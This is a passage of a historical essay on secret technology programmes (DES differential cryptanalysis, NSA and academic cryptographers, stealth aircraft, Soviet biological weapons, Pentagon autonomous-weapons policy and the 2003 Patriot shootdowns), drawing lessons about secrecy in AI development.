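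1. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in chosen bits. Mixing in the key leaves the difference unchanged, because the same key bits flip the same positions in both messages: (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.
2. The S-boxes do change the difference, but unevenly. When two inputs to the first S-box differ by the pattern 110100, their outputs differ by 0010 a quarter of the time. If all sixteen output patterns were equally likely, the figure would be one in sixteen.
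3. The attacker links likely differences from round to round and multiplies their probabilities. This gives a prediction of the difference near the end. The prediction is wrong for almost every pair of messages, so the attacker needs an enormous number of pairs.
4. When a pair seems to fit, the attacker works backwards to the key. Suppose that two inputs to the first S-box differed by 110100 and the outputs by 0100. Only the inputs 010011 and 100111 do that. Since the attacker knows the bits as they were before the machine added the key, only two of the 64 possible values remain for six bits of the key. Pairs with other differences can then rule out one of the two.

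Against a version of DES with eight rounds, this took less than two minutes on a personal computer of the time. Their first paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, beat exhaustive search, which means trying every key, for up to fifteen rounds. They later extended the attack to all sixteen. It then needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴, while exhaustive search needs 2⁵⁵ trials, or 3.6 × 10¹⁶. (A symmetry in DES lets the searcher test two keys with each trial.)

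The attack therefore needed 256 times fewer encryptions, but it was still impractical. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, pointed out that the victim's machine would have to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of chosen messages, whereas an attacker can try keys on his own computers. Diffie and Hellman had estimated that a purpose-built machine costing $20 million could try every DES key in about a day.

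DES resisted so well because its designers had known about the attack. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) confirmed that IBM's team knew of it by 1974 and called it the "T attack". One of their design rules was that no input difference could produce any one output difference more than a quarter of the time. The pattern 110100 in step 2 is at that limit. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage in codebreaking.

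Their silence harmed civilians. Many people suspected the designers of hiding a deliberate weakness in DES, when in fact they had strengthened it against the attack. Other designers built ciphers without knowing about the attack. Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version of one such cipher, FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, with about 128 chosen messages. They needed less than 0.2 seconds to break a variant of DES that its inventor had promoted as faster and equally secure. Anyone who relied on such ciphers in the 1980s was vulnerable to the few organisations that knew about the attack.

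Even the confirmation was partial, because Coppersmith refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known.

### How long the leads lasted

The table gives the secret lead for each discovery.

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
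| A working cipher based on two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing a key by exchanging powers | Williamson, between January 1974 and August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, and others, 1990 | About 16 years |

The last figure is a minimum, because the NSA may have known the technique before IBM did. Biham and Shamir give 18 years because they count up to when Coppersmith told them that IBM had known it. The fact that a government had discovered public-key cryptography first stayed secret even longer, for almost 28 years after Ellis's report.

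Outsiders probably caught up quickly on public-key cryptography because they had come to need it. Companies were linking their computers, and strangers who wanted to do business over a network had no safe way to share keys in advance. The mathematics was already in textbooks, so the hard part was asking Ellis's question. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's cipher. The MIT group took ten months to find an answer after Diffie and Hellman asked the question in public. One comparison proves little, but a published problem does reach many more people who might solve it.

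Far fewer outsiders were looking for ways to break ciphers. Businesses would pay for a good code but had less use for an attack. Academics had no modern cipher as good as DES to practise on until DES itself was published in 1977. IBM had hardened DES against differential cryptanalysis, so early experiments with the technique would have looked discouraging. Several of the first public steps came from work on FEAL, a weaker cipher. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a four-round version in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990.

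Most ideas that would make an AI model more capable resemble public-key cryptography in that companies want them as much as armies do and have many people looking for them. A secret programme is more likely to gain a long lead in a technique that only soldiers or spies would want, such as a way of sabotaging another country's models.

### The NSA and the academics

The NSA considered the Diffie-Hellman method classified even though its inventors had used no classified material, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). NSA officials spent the next few years looking for a way to restrain people they had little authority over.

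In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing research on cryptography might break arms export laws. Reporters from *Science* magazine discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who found nothing in the classification order of the time or the Atomic Energy Act to prevent publication. Schwartz thought a prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 was conceivable but might fail on First Amendment free-speech grounds. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend him but couldn't go to jail in his place.

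That October, Hellman was due at a conference at Cornell University with two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, who would normally have presented their own work. Schwartz advised against it because a tenured professor could better survive a long court case. The students stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and nobody was prosecuted.

Hellman had earlier tried to keep out of the NSA's way by asking which subjects he should avoid, but its staff would not tell him. A list of subjects to avoid can reveal what is secret, which had also worried Groves in 1943, when his censors had to give journalists a list of forbidden words.

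The government had stronger legal authority over patents. In April 1978 the inventors of the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler, received a secrecy order on their patent application, without explanation. Reason's *Data Privacy* gives the penalty for breaking such an order as two years in jail, a $10,000 fine and loss of the patent. The same month George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

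These orders rest on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made wartime rules permanent. Patent officials compare applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the inventor may not reveal the invention, and the patent is delayed. In peacetime the government must renew each order every year. The current list of sensitive subjects is classified. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) found that the last readable version, from 1971, includes solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can claim compensation, but a congressional committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

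At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government had imposed 356 new ones in the previous twelve months, up from 45 in the same period four years earlier. The Navy requested 168 of the new orders and the NSA requested two. None of the new orders was on a private inventor's application, though private inventors had received 76 orders over the four years before. The mildest orders only forbid export, while the strictest classify the invention, according to the federation's *Invention Secrecy*.

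The act applies only to people who seek a patent. If a professor publishes a paper instead, or a company keeps a method as a trade secret, the patent office has no application to examine. Nestor adds that changes to patent law in 2013 gave inventors more freedom to publish before they apply, so a secrecy order can arrive after the invention is already public.

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman had become director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He went to California to ask the academics why they cared about codes, since in his experience the only private buyers were drug dealers. They told him businesses would soon need to protect their computers and the government would not do it for them. Inman still tried to get a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but found no support in Congress or the Carter administration. He then arranged for researchers to submit papers to the NSA voluntarily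 before publication, much as physicists had sent theirs to Breit's committee in 1940. The arrangement lasted about ten years before, in Inman's words, it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

The NSA had more success where the government was paying or setting the rules. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American science. It still approved the grant that Rivest used for RSA. According to the internal history, the proposal was so general that nobody at the agency saw the threat. When Adleman applied in 1979, the NSA offered to fund him itself. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified, and eventually got his grant from the foundation.

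The NSA pressed IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so the cut from 64 to 56 made the search 256 times easier. At 48 bits, the machine Diffie and Hellman imagined would have finished in five minutes. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false", a denial that Corrigan-Gibbs calls misleading at best. Everyone could see that the shorter key weakened the cipher, but the NSA had also helped to keep one of the cipher's strengths secret.

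Export controls were probably the biggest obstacle to the use of strong encryption. For years American companies could not freely sell it abroad, and many sold foreign customers versions of their products with 40-bit keys, which the same machine could have searched in about a second. The government dropped most of these limits in 2000.

None of this stopped the research from spreading. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, and the MIT group offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. About 7,000 people asked for it. According to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998), a panel advising Inman reported two years later that public cryptography was already producing technology once available only to specialists. The researchers did not need a government laboratory or scarce materials, and their results could spread through talks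 before journals printed them. The NSA also could not argue its case in detail without disclosing what it knew.

The damage Inman had feared was slow to come, because for years few people outside governments used strong encryption, and many who did made mistakes that an intelligence agency could exploit. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that, given the choice again, he would have asked how quickly the academics could get their systems into use. He had in mind the theft of design files for the F-35 fighter, which he blamed partly on weak encryption outside government.

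## Stealth aircraft and Soviet biological weapons, 1972–1992

The American stealth aircraft and Soviet biological weapons programmes were harder to hide than GCHQ's secret cipher, which could fit in a filing cabinet, because they needed runways, factories and thousands of workers. The US Air Force kept its aircraft in the Nevada desert and flew them only at night. The Soviet government left many of its weapons laboratories in plain view and gave them civilian work as cover.

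### A public theory and a secret aircraft

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the part that an aircraft reflects. Engineers measure how strongly an aircraft reflects by its radar cross-section, σ. The waves spread out on the way there and again on the way back, so the returning signal weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The greatest distance *R* at which a given radar can detect the aircraft therefore follows

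*R* ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 16%, so small improvements are nearly useless. Reducing the cross-section ten-thousandfold shortens the range to a tenth, which opens gaps between radar stations whose coverage used to overlap.

Designers who want such a large reduction have to predict how a shape will reflect before they build it. A Soviet physicist had published much of what they needed. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, started from the fact that radio waves drive electric currents in a metal surface, and that these currents send out waves of their own. The usual calculation treated every exposed patch of metal as part of an endless flat sheet, with a current density of

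j⁰ = (c / 2π) [n × H₀]

Here c is the speed of light, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface and H₀ is the magnetic field of the incoming wave. This formula is inaccurate near an edge, so Ufimtsev added a second current, j¹, which matters mainly within about a wavelength of the edge. He calculated the waves this current produces by treating each edge as the edge of an infinite wedge, a problem mathematicians had already solved. If an aircraft consists of flat panels tilted away from the radar, the main reflections miss the radar, and the edges produce much of the signal that still returns to it.

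The Soviet air force neither classified this work nor used it, according to Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified records on stealth. The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971 and approved the translation for unlimited public release. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the aircraft maker Lockheed, found the translation and took it to his boss. Lockheed's engineers then wrote a program called Echo 1 to predict radar reflections. DARPA's *Stealth* explains that the program could calculate in only two dimensions, so the engineers designed an aircraft made of flat facets.

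In 1974 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, asked five companies how far they could reduce an aircraft's radar reflection. It did not ask Lockheed, and its staff did not know that Lockheed had already worked on the problem for the CIA's secret spy planes. After the CIA let Lockheed describe that work, DARPA admitted the company to the study on a $1 contract, and Lockheed won the competition that followed.

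Lockheed's first demonstrator, Have Blue, flew on 1 December 1977 at Groom Lake in Nevada, also known as Area 51. The two Have Blue aircraft made 88 flights between them, and mechanical faults destroyed both, according to Scofield, a retired Air Force general. By then William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, had told officers to start designing a fighter and "make the program black". Lockheed received the contract for that aircraft, the F-117, in November 1978. The security staff originally aimed to protect the technology for three to five years, according to Pioneers of Stealth's *The Advent of Stealth*.

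### Night flights from Tonopah

The F-117 first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983, when its unit had ten aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) describes life at the unit's base, a largely abandoned wartime airfield in central Nevada. The base grew to about 2,500 people, most of whom flew in from Nellis Air Force Base, near Las Vegas, on Monday and went home on Friday. Officially, the unit tested electronics on the A-7, an ageing attack aircraft with a cockpit similar to the F-117's.

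Al Whitley, the first operational pilot to fly the F-117, agreed to join the programme in 1980 without knowing what he would fly. For five years his wife knew only that he was away all week and that she must not ask where. They were watching the evening news together when the Pentagon confirmed that the aircraft existed, and he could still only nod.

This secrecy limited how the Air Force could use the F-117. Its pilots could not train with other units during the day. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used the aircraft in the American air strikes on Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it.

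By then many people outside the programme knew that the aircraft existed. In May 1986, *What You Don't See Is What You Get* (Sweetman, 1986), published in *The Washington Post*, described at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters that the Pentagon refused to acknowledge. At about 2 a.m. on 11 July, an F-117 crashed in the mountains near Bakersfield, California, killing the pilot and starting a 150-acre fire.

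Air Force officers closed the crash site to the public as a "national security area" and barred civilian aircraft from flying over it below 8,500 feet. Guards with rifles kept reporters four miles away, and officers ordered firefighters and county officials to say nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Stealth Jet Believed to Have Crashed*. Air Force crews reportedly replaced the wreckage with pieces of an older jet. A congressional investigator still told the newspaper that the aircraft was "clearly the F-19". Thirteen days later, government auditors told a House subcommittee that Lockheed had poor control of documents in a special access programme, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1986).

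The investigator was right about the crash but had the wrong name. Newspapers reported about 50 aircraft in service, roughly twice the true figure. A toy company sold a model of the "F-19" that looked little like the real aircraft. In August 1985, the government's own analysts wrote a Top Secret intelligence estimate of how the Soviet Union might react to stealth. It included a drawing copied from the magazine *Aviation Week* that was guesswork and considerably wrong. Richelson takes this as a sign that the Air Force may have kept its data from the analysts.

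After an A-7 crashed in late 1987, journalists discovered that its pilot belonged to the same unit as the man killed near Bakersfield. Experts then guessed correctly that the stealth pilots used the A-7s to practise by day.

The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 on 10 November 1988, by which time Lockheed had delivered 52 of the 59 aircraft on order. Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* (1988) attributes the disclosure mainly to the need to fly the aircraft by day with other units. The Air Force was also about to display its B-2 stealth bomber, and officials could no longer justify the cost of keeping the F-117 completely hidden. They still refused to disclose its price, size, speed, combat role or materials. Lockheed production workers had gone to court, alleging that dangerous chemicals in the plant were making them ill.

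Officials released one photograph of the F-117, taken at an angle. Five months later, *Aviation Week* published a grainy telephoto picture that revealed the aircraft's full outline, according to the magazine's *From The Archives*. The F-117 first saw combat in Panama in December 1989, and in the 1991 Gulf War its pilots flew 1,300 missions without losing an aircraft.

The F-117 stayed officially secret for seven years and five months, from its first flight to its acknowledgement. The American lead in stealth lasted much longer. According to DARPA, Russia first flew a stealth combat aircraft in 2010 and China in 2011. The theory had been published in 1962, but building the aircraft also took coatings, factory skills and flight computers that could keep such an awkward shape in the air. Public-key cryptography needed only a few mathematicians once somebody had asked the right question. A new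 way of training AI models would probably be easier to copy than stealth but harder than public-key cryptography, because a rival could read it in an afternoon but might need months of engineering to make it work at scale.

### Bad news about the A-12

The Navy began work on its own stealth attack aircraft in 1984. The A-12 (unrelated to a Lockheed spy plane of the same name) was a special access programme from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics signed a contract to develop it and build eight test aircraft, with a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion and the first flight due in June 1990.

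By January 1991 the A-12 was at least $1 billion over budget, 8,000 pounds overweight and eighteen months late, and it had never flown. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused to bail out the contractors, and the Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January. Cheney had assured Congress as recently as 26 April 1990 that the programme was doing well. Other people in the Pentagon had reason to think otherwise, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reports:

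| Date | Source of the warning | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | Up to $200 million over the ceiling | The programme manager gave his superiors a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's office | $500 million over the ceiling and two years late | Officials shelved it |
| 27 March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | $1 billion over budget and a year late | His boss, the head of procurement, did not take it seriously |
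| 4 May 1990 | The contractors, informally | Very likely to exceed the ceiling | Navy officers decided not to tell the assistant secretary in charge |
| 1 June 1990 | The contractors, officially | Severe delays and overruns | Cheney's department ordered inquiries |

On 31 May, the day before the official notice, the Navy had committed another $1.2 billion to buy six aircraft.

The special access rules made it harder for anyone outside the programme to check on it. Its managers kept out officials who worked for Cheney and for the Navy secretary, dropped standard reporting procedures and passed on information by word of mouth. According to Aviation Week (1990), they also never sent Navy headquarters one of the routine performance reports, because the software that produced it ran on a computer in an uncleared building. Christle came in to review the programme on 26 March 1990 and found the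 overrun a day after getting access to the classified data.

Some of this secrecy was probably unnecessary. Congress had already declared that the Pentagon could disclose unclassified data on the A-12 without harming national security (Congressional Research Service, 1989).

The Navy's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach, concluded that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the trouble but that people had not operated them properly. The Inspector General considered this account accurate and agreed with all of Beach's recommendations. Beach criticised the programme manager's judgement and found that the contractors should have reported the rising costs. He noted that they had an incentive not to, because the government would have reduced their regular payments if anyone had forecast an overrun. One admiral reportedly refused to take a problem to the assistant secretary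 without a solution, in case he was given one he did not like.

Beach's explanation fits the last few months best. Christle's $1 billion estimate came up in two briefings that Cheney attended, so secrecy did not keep it from him, but his subordinates told him they had the problem under control. Secrecy probably did more harm in 1988 and 1989, when a sceptical outsider with access might have found the trouble while it was cheaper to fix. Secrecy alone can't have ruined the aircraft, because the F-117 had similarly strict rules and succeeded. But Lockheed had flown two demonstrators before building the F-117, while the A-12's builders had too little experience with the composite materials they were using.

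Those builders later argued in court that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth that it had gained in earlier secret programmes. If so, secrecy also contributed to the technical failure. In 2011 the Supreme Court left the claim undecided because the courts could not examine it without exposing military secrets. The parties settled in 2014.

### Medicines and weapons in the same buildings

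The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. It has no inspectors. In April 1974, before the treaty took effect, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines.

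Biopreparat became the centre of the largest known biological weapons programme, with 30,000 to 40,000 employees. It had five main institutes for military research, three pilot plants and five factories that could produce either civilian goods or weapons. The idea of such factories dated from the 1950s, when Soviet planners began hiding capacity for wartime weapons production inside new civilian plants. Scientists in the network bred germs that resisted several antibiotics, and used genetic engineering to give others new ways of causing disease.

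The cover worked partly because Biopreparat did make medicines, and many of its staff had ordinary scientific careers. Former officials described layers of cover stories, which they called legends. Outsiders and junior staff were told that an institute did civilian biology. People who handled dangerous germs might be told that they were developing defences against enemy weapons. Only a smaller group knew that the weapons were for attack, and they too had a justification. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, recalled that when he joined, an official told him about the treaty and said the Americans were surely breaking it too.

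The same experiment could support more than one of these stories. Soviet military scientists developed a harmless strain of anthrax for vaccines, then made it resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and the drugs together. Anyone who could do that could probably make deadly strains resistant too, and *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* suggests that Soviet scientists did. A visitor who read the laboratory's notes on the vaccine would have found sound medical research.

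### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The army also ran its own biological weapons laboratories. One, Compound 19, was in the industrial city of Sverdlovsk. On 2 April 1979 the machines there ran for several hours without a filter on an exhaust vent, because workers had removed a clogged one and not replaced it. Anthrax spores drifted over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the missing filter to a miscommunication.

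People who inhale anthrax usually die unless they are treated promptly. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* reports 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths in 43 days, from a release of perhaps only a few milligrams. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths and one article reported as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

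Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. Anthrax infects cattle, and people can catch it by eating infected meat, although this is rare. American officials suspected a weapons accident by 1980 but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had examined the evidence for the US government, found the Soviet explanation plausible.

Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from the autopsies from the KGB. The samples later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them in bad meat. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city to find out where each victim had been during the day in early April 1979. Most of the locations fell in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the city's edge. Farther along the same line, farm animals had died in six villages.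 The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April, whereas bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it.

Meselson's team published this in 1994, fifteen years after the accident. President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted in May 1992 that the military was responsible.

### Defectors and visible buildings

The accident drew attention to an army laboratory, but Biopreparat was not exposed until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told the British that the programme was ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, so for a time their governments knew more about the programme than their voters did. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

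Pasechnik defected more than fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded, twice as long as the F-117 stayed officially secret after its first flight. The Pentagon had reason to reveal the aircraft because it wanted to use it freely and owning it was legal. Soviet leaders could not announce their weapons without admitting that they had broken a treaty. A government might well reveal a secret AI system built to help its generals plan once secrecy got in the way of using it, but if the system broke the law or an international agreement, outsiders would probably learn of it only through an accident or a defector.

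The two programmes also left different traces. Anyone who saw Tonopah could tell that it was a military base with something to hide. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's factories too, but the pictures did not settle what they were for. Bayes' rule shows why. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a site makes weapons by

P(evidence | weapons) / P(evidence | medicines)

A weapons institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two storeys tall. Suppose that 80% of weapons plants and 60% of large vaccine plants have tanks like these. Seeing them multiplies the odds that a plant makes weapons by only 1.3, which raises a probability of one in ten to about one in eight. A chamber for testing how germs spread after an explosion would be much stronger evidence, but it is indoors, out of sight. Data centres present a similar problem because the same chips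 can train commercial or military models, and China's policy of joining civilian and military research makes the two harder to tell apart.

Even site visits did not end the dispute over whether each side had an offensive programme. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites, including Obolensk. They left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but their hosts had a peaceful or defensive explanation for whatever they found. That December Alibek joined a Soviet team on a return visit to American sites. He expected to find the secret weapons programme that had justified his career, but found old weapons buildings that the Americans had abandoned or converted to other uses. By his account, his superiors in Moscow still wanted a report that accused the United States of breaking the treaty.

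## Autonomy in weapons, 1983–2026

The US military did much of its early AI research in the open. DARPA had funded the first stealth aircraft in secret, but in 1983 it publicly announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. DARPA won money from Congress by pointing to competition from Japan, whose government had recently started a large AI programme. By 1993 DARPA had spent about $1 billion, much of it at universities and companies whose researchers published their results.

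DARPA organised the work around three machines that the services might want: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help admirals manage a battle at sea. It hoped that building them would force researchers to produce better chips, computer vision and speech recognition. In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre of road near Denver at walking pace. Shadows caused errors in its vision software, and DARPA gave up on the vehicle a few years later. Much of the programme's other software followed hand-written rules and failed in situations that its engineers had not foreseen. The best-known success was DART, a program that grew out of DARPA's research and that planners used to schedule transport in the 1991 Gulf War. Agency officials later claimed that it had repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

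### Project Maven and the companies' lead

In the 1980s DARPA had to pay for powerful parallel computers because few other customers wanted them. By 2012 video games had created a mass market for parallel chips. That year three researchers at the University of Toronto used two ordinary graphics cards to train a program that beat all its rivals at recognising objects in photographs, and Google soon bought their company. Internet companies had the pictures, text and computers to train such programs, and the money to hire people who knew how. The Pentagon had less of each and often took years to buy software.

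In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered defence and intelligence agencies to buy advanced models faster, to close "the capability gap" that leaves their own staff behind the public.

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first large attempt to use technology companies' AI methods. Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, set it up in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's software marked vehicles, people and buildings in the footage, and analysts decided what to do about them.

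Google supplied some of the technology without publicising its role. Its employees found out, and journalists reported the work in March 2018, about six months after the contract began. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a rule it dropped in 2025.

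The Pentagon lost a supplier because of the protest, but other companies, notably the data firm Palantir, carried on the project. The protest also showed that a military contract is hard to keep quiet in a company whose staff talk freely to each other and have not signed up for secret work. Lockheed's stealth engineers had kept quiet for years, but they held clearances and knew they were building weapons.

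### Who decides to fire

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, distinguishes weapons by what their operators still do.

| Degree of control | Common name | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Chooses the particular target or group of targets | A missile that homes in on a tank its operator picked |
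| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | An air-defence battery in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon and cannot step in afterwards | A drone that circles an area and dives on any radar it detects |

Under the directive, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chose its target. Choosing a particular formation of enemy tanks is specific enough, but choosing "any tank of this model" is not. If a soldier sends a drone into a valley to destroy any tanks of that model it finds, the drone is therefore autonomous, even though the soldier chose the valley and the model.

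The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that their design leave the people in charge of them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a human in the loop. That phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision. The services must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Lawyers must review it, and trained operators must have a clear way to switch it off.

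Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment.

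In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cancel the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it, but Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the waiver a significant loophole.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review or the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or officials had granted waivers. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews again, the Pentagon would not comment on any particular weapon. An earlier Congressional Research Service briefing reported no lethal autonomous weapons known to be in the American inventory, though this refers only to what was publicly known.

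The 2023 text stayed in force through 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a further review every year. The memorandum also called for a classified annex to itself. The deadline for the update fell on 3 September, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version since. If it has issued one privately, the text available to the public is no longer in force.

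Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected to the hurry in a letter that month (Gallego, 2026). He warned that badly tested weapons could attack American troops, and that an enemy might trick the weapons into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. Congress was meanwhile considering its own rules. The House's draft defence bill left more to the Pentagon than the Senate's did. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Arms Control Association judged it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass.

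The department is also reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Congress may not give the command the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

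Patriot, an American air-defence system, was the main defence against Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But the batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

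The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming towards them. They sent the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. Their battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not directly ask headquarters what else might be flying there. They fired, killing both airmen.

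On 2 April another battery's software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original 2012 directive, writes in his book *Army of None* that the officer in charge saw an apparent missile and told the crew to ready their launchers, but did not tell them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

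Between these two incidents, as Fox News reported, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter. The pilot thought the battery was Iraqi and attacked the radar.

The Defense Science Board found three main problems:

- The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed "very poorly". Training exercises had shown this many times, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, radar planes and warships did not reliably share what they could see, so a battery could be "very much alone".
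- Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

The panel recommended fixing the identification equipment, sharing more information and giving operators more control. It also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. A better radio on the Tornado might have saved its crew without any change in who decided to fire, so the usual explanation, that the Army gave Patriot too much autonomy, is fair but incomplete.

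Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Patriot crews had been taught something close to it, because a crew that stopped to question each warning in a heavy missile attack could die before it finished. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with the least tended to distrust it. Survey respondents are a poor substitute for a trained crew under fire, but the result suggests that a short course on an AI system could make its operators trust it more without making them much better at judging it.

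The crews' trust would have been better placed in the kind of war Patriot's designers had in mind. In Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Suppose that the software recognises every missile and mistakes a friendly flight for a missile with probability *f*. The chance that a missile warning is correct is then

9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*)

If *f* is one in 10,000, the software will raise about four false alarms, and a warning will be correct only 69% of the time. With the same nine missiles but only 90 friendly flights, a warning would be correct 99.9% of the time. The software could therefore appear almost perfect in a test with few friendly aircraft, but that result would be little evidence of how safe it would be in Iraq.

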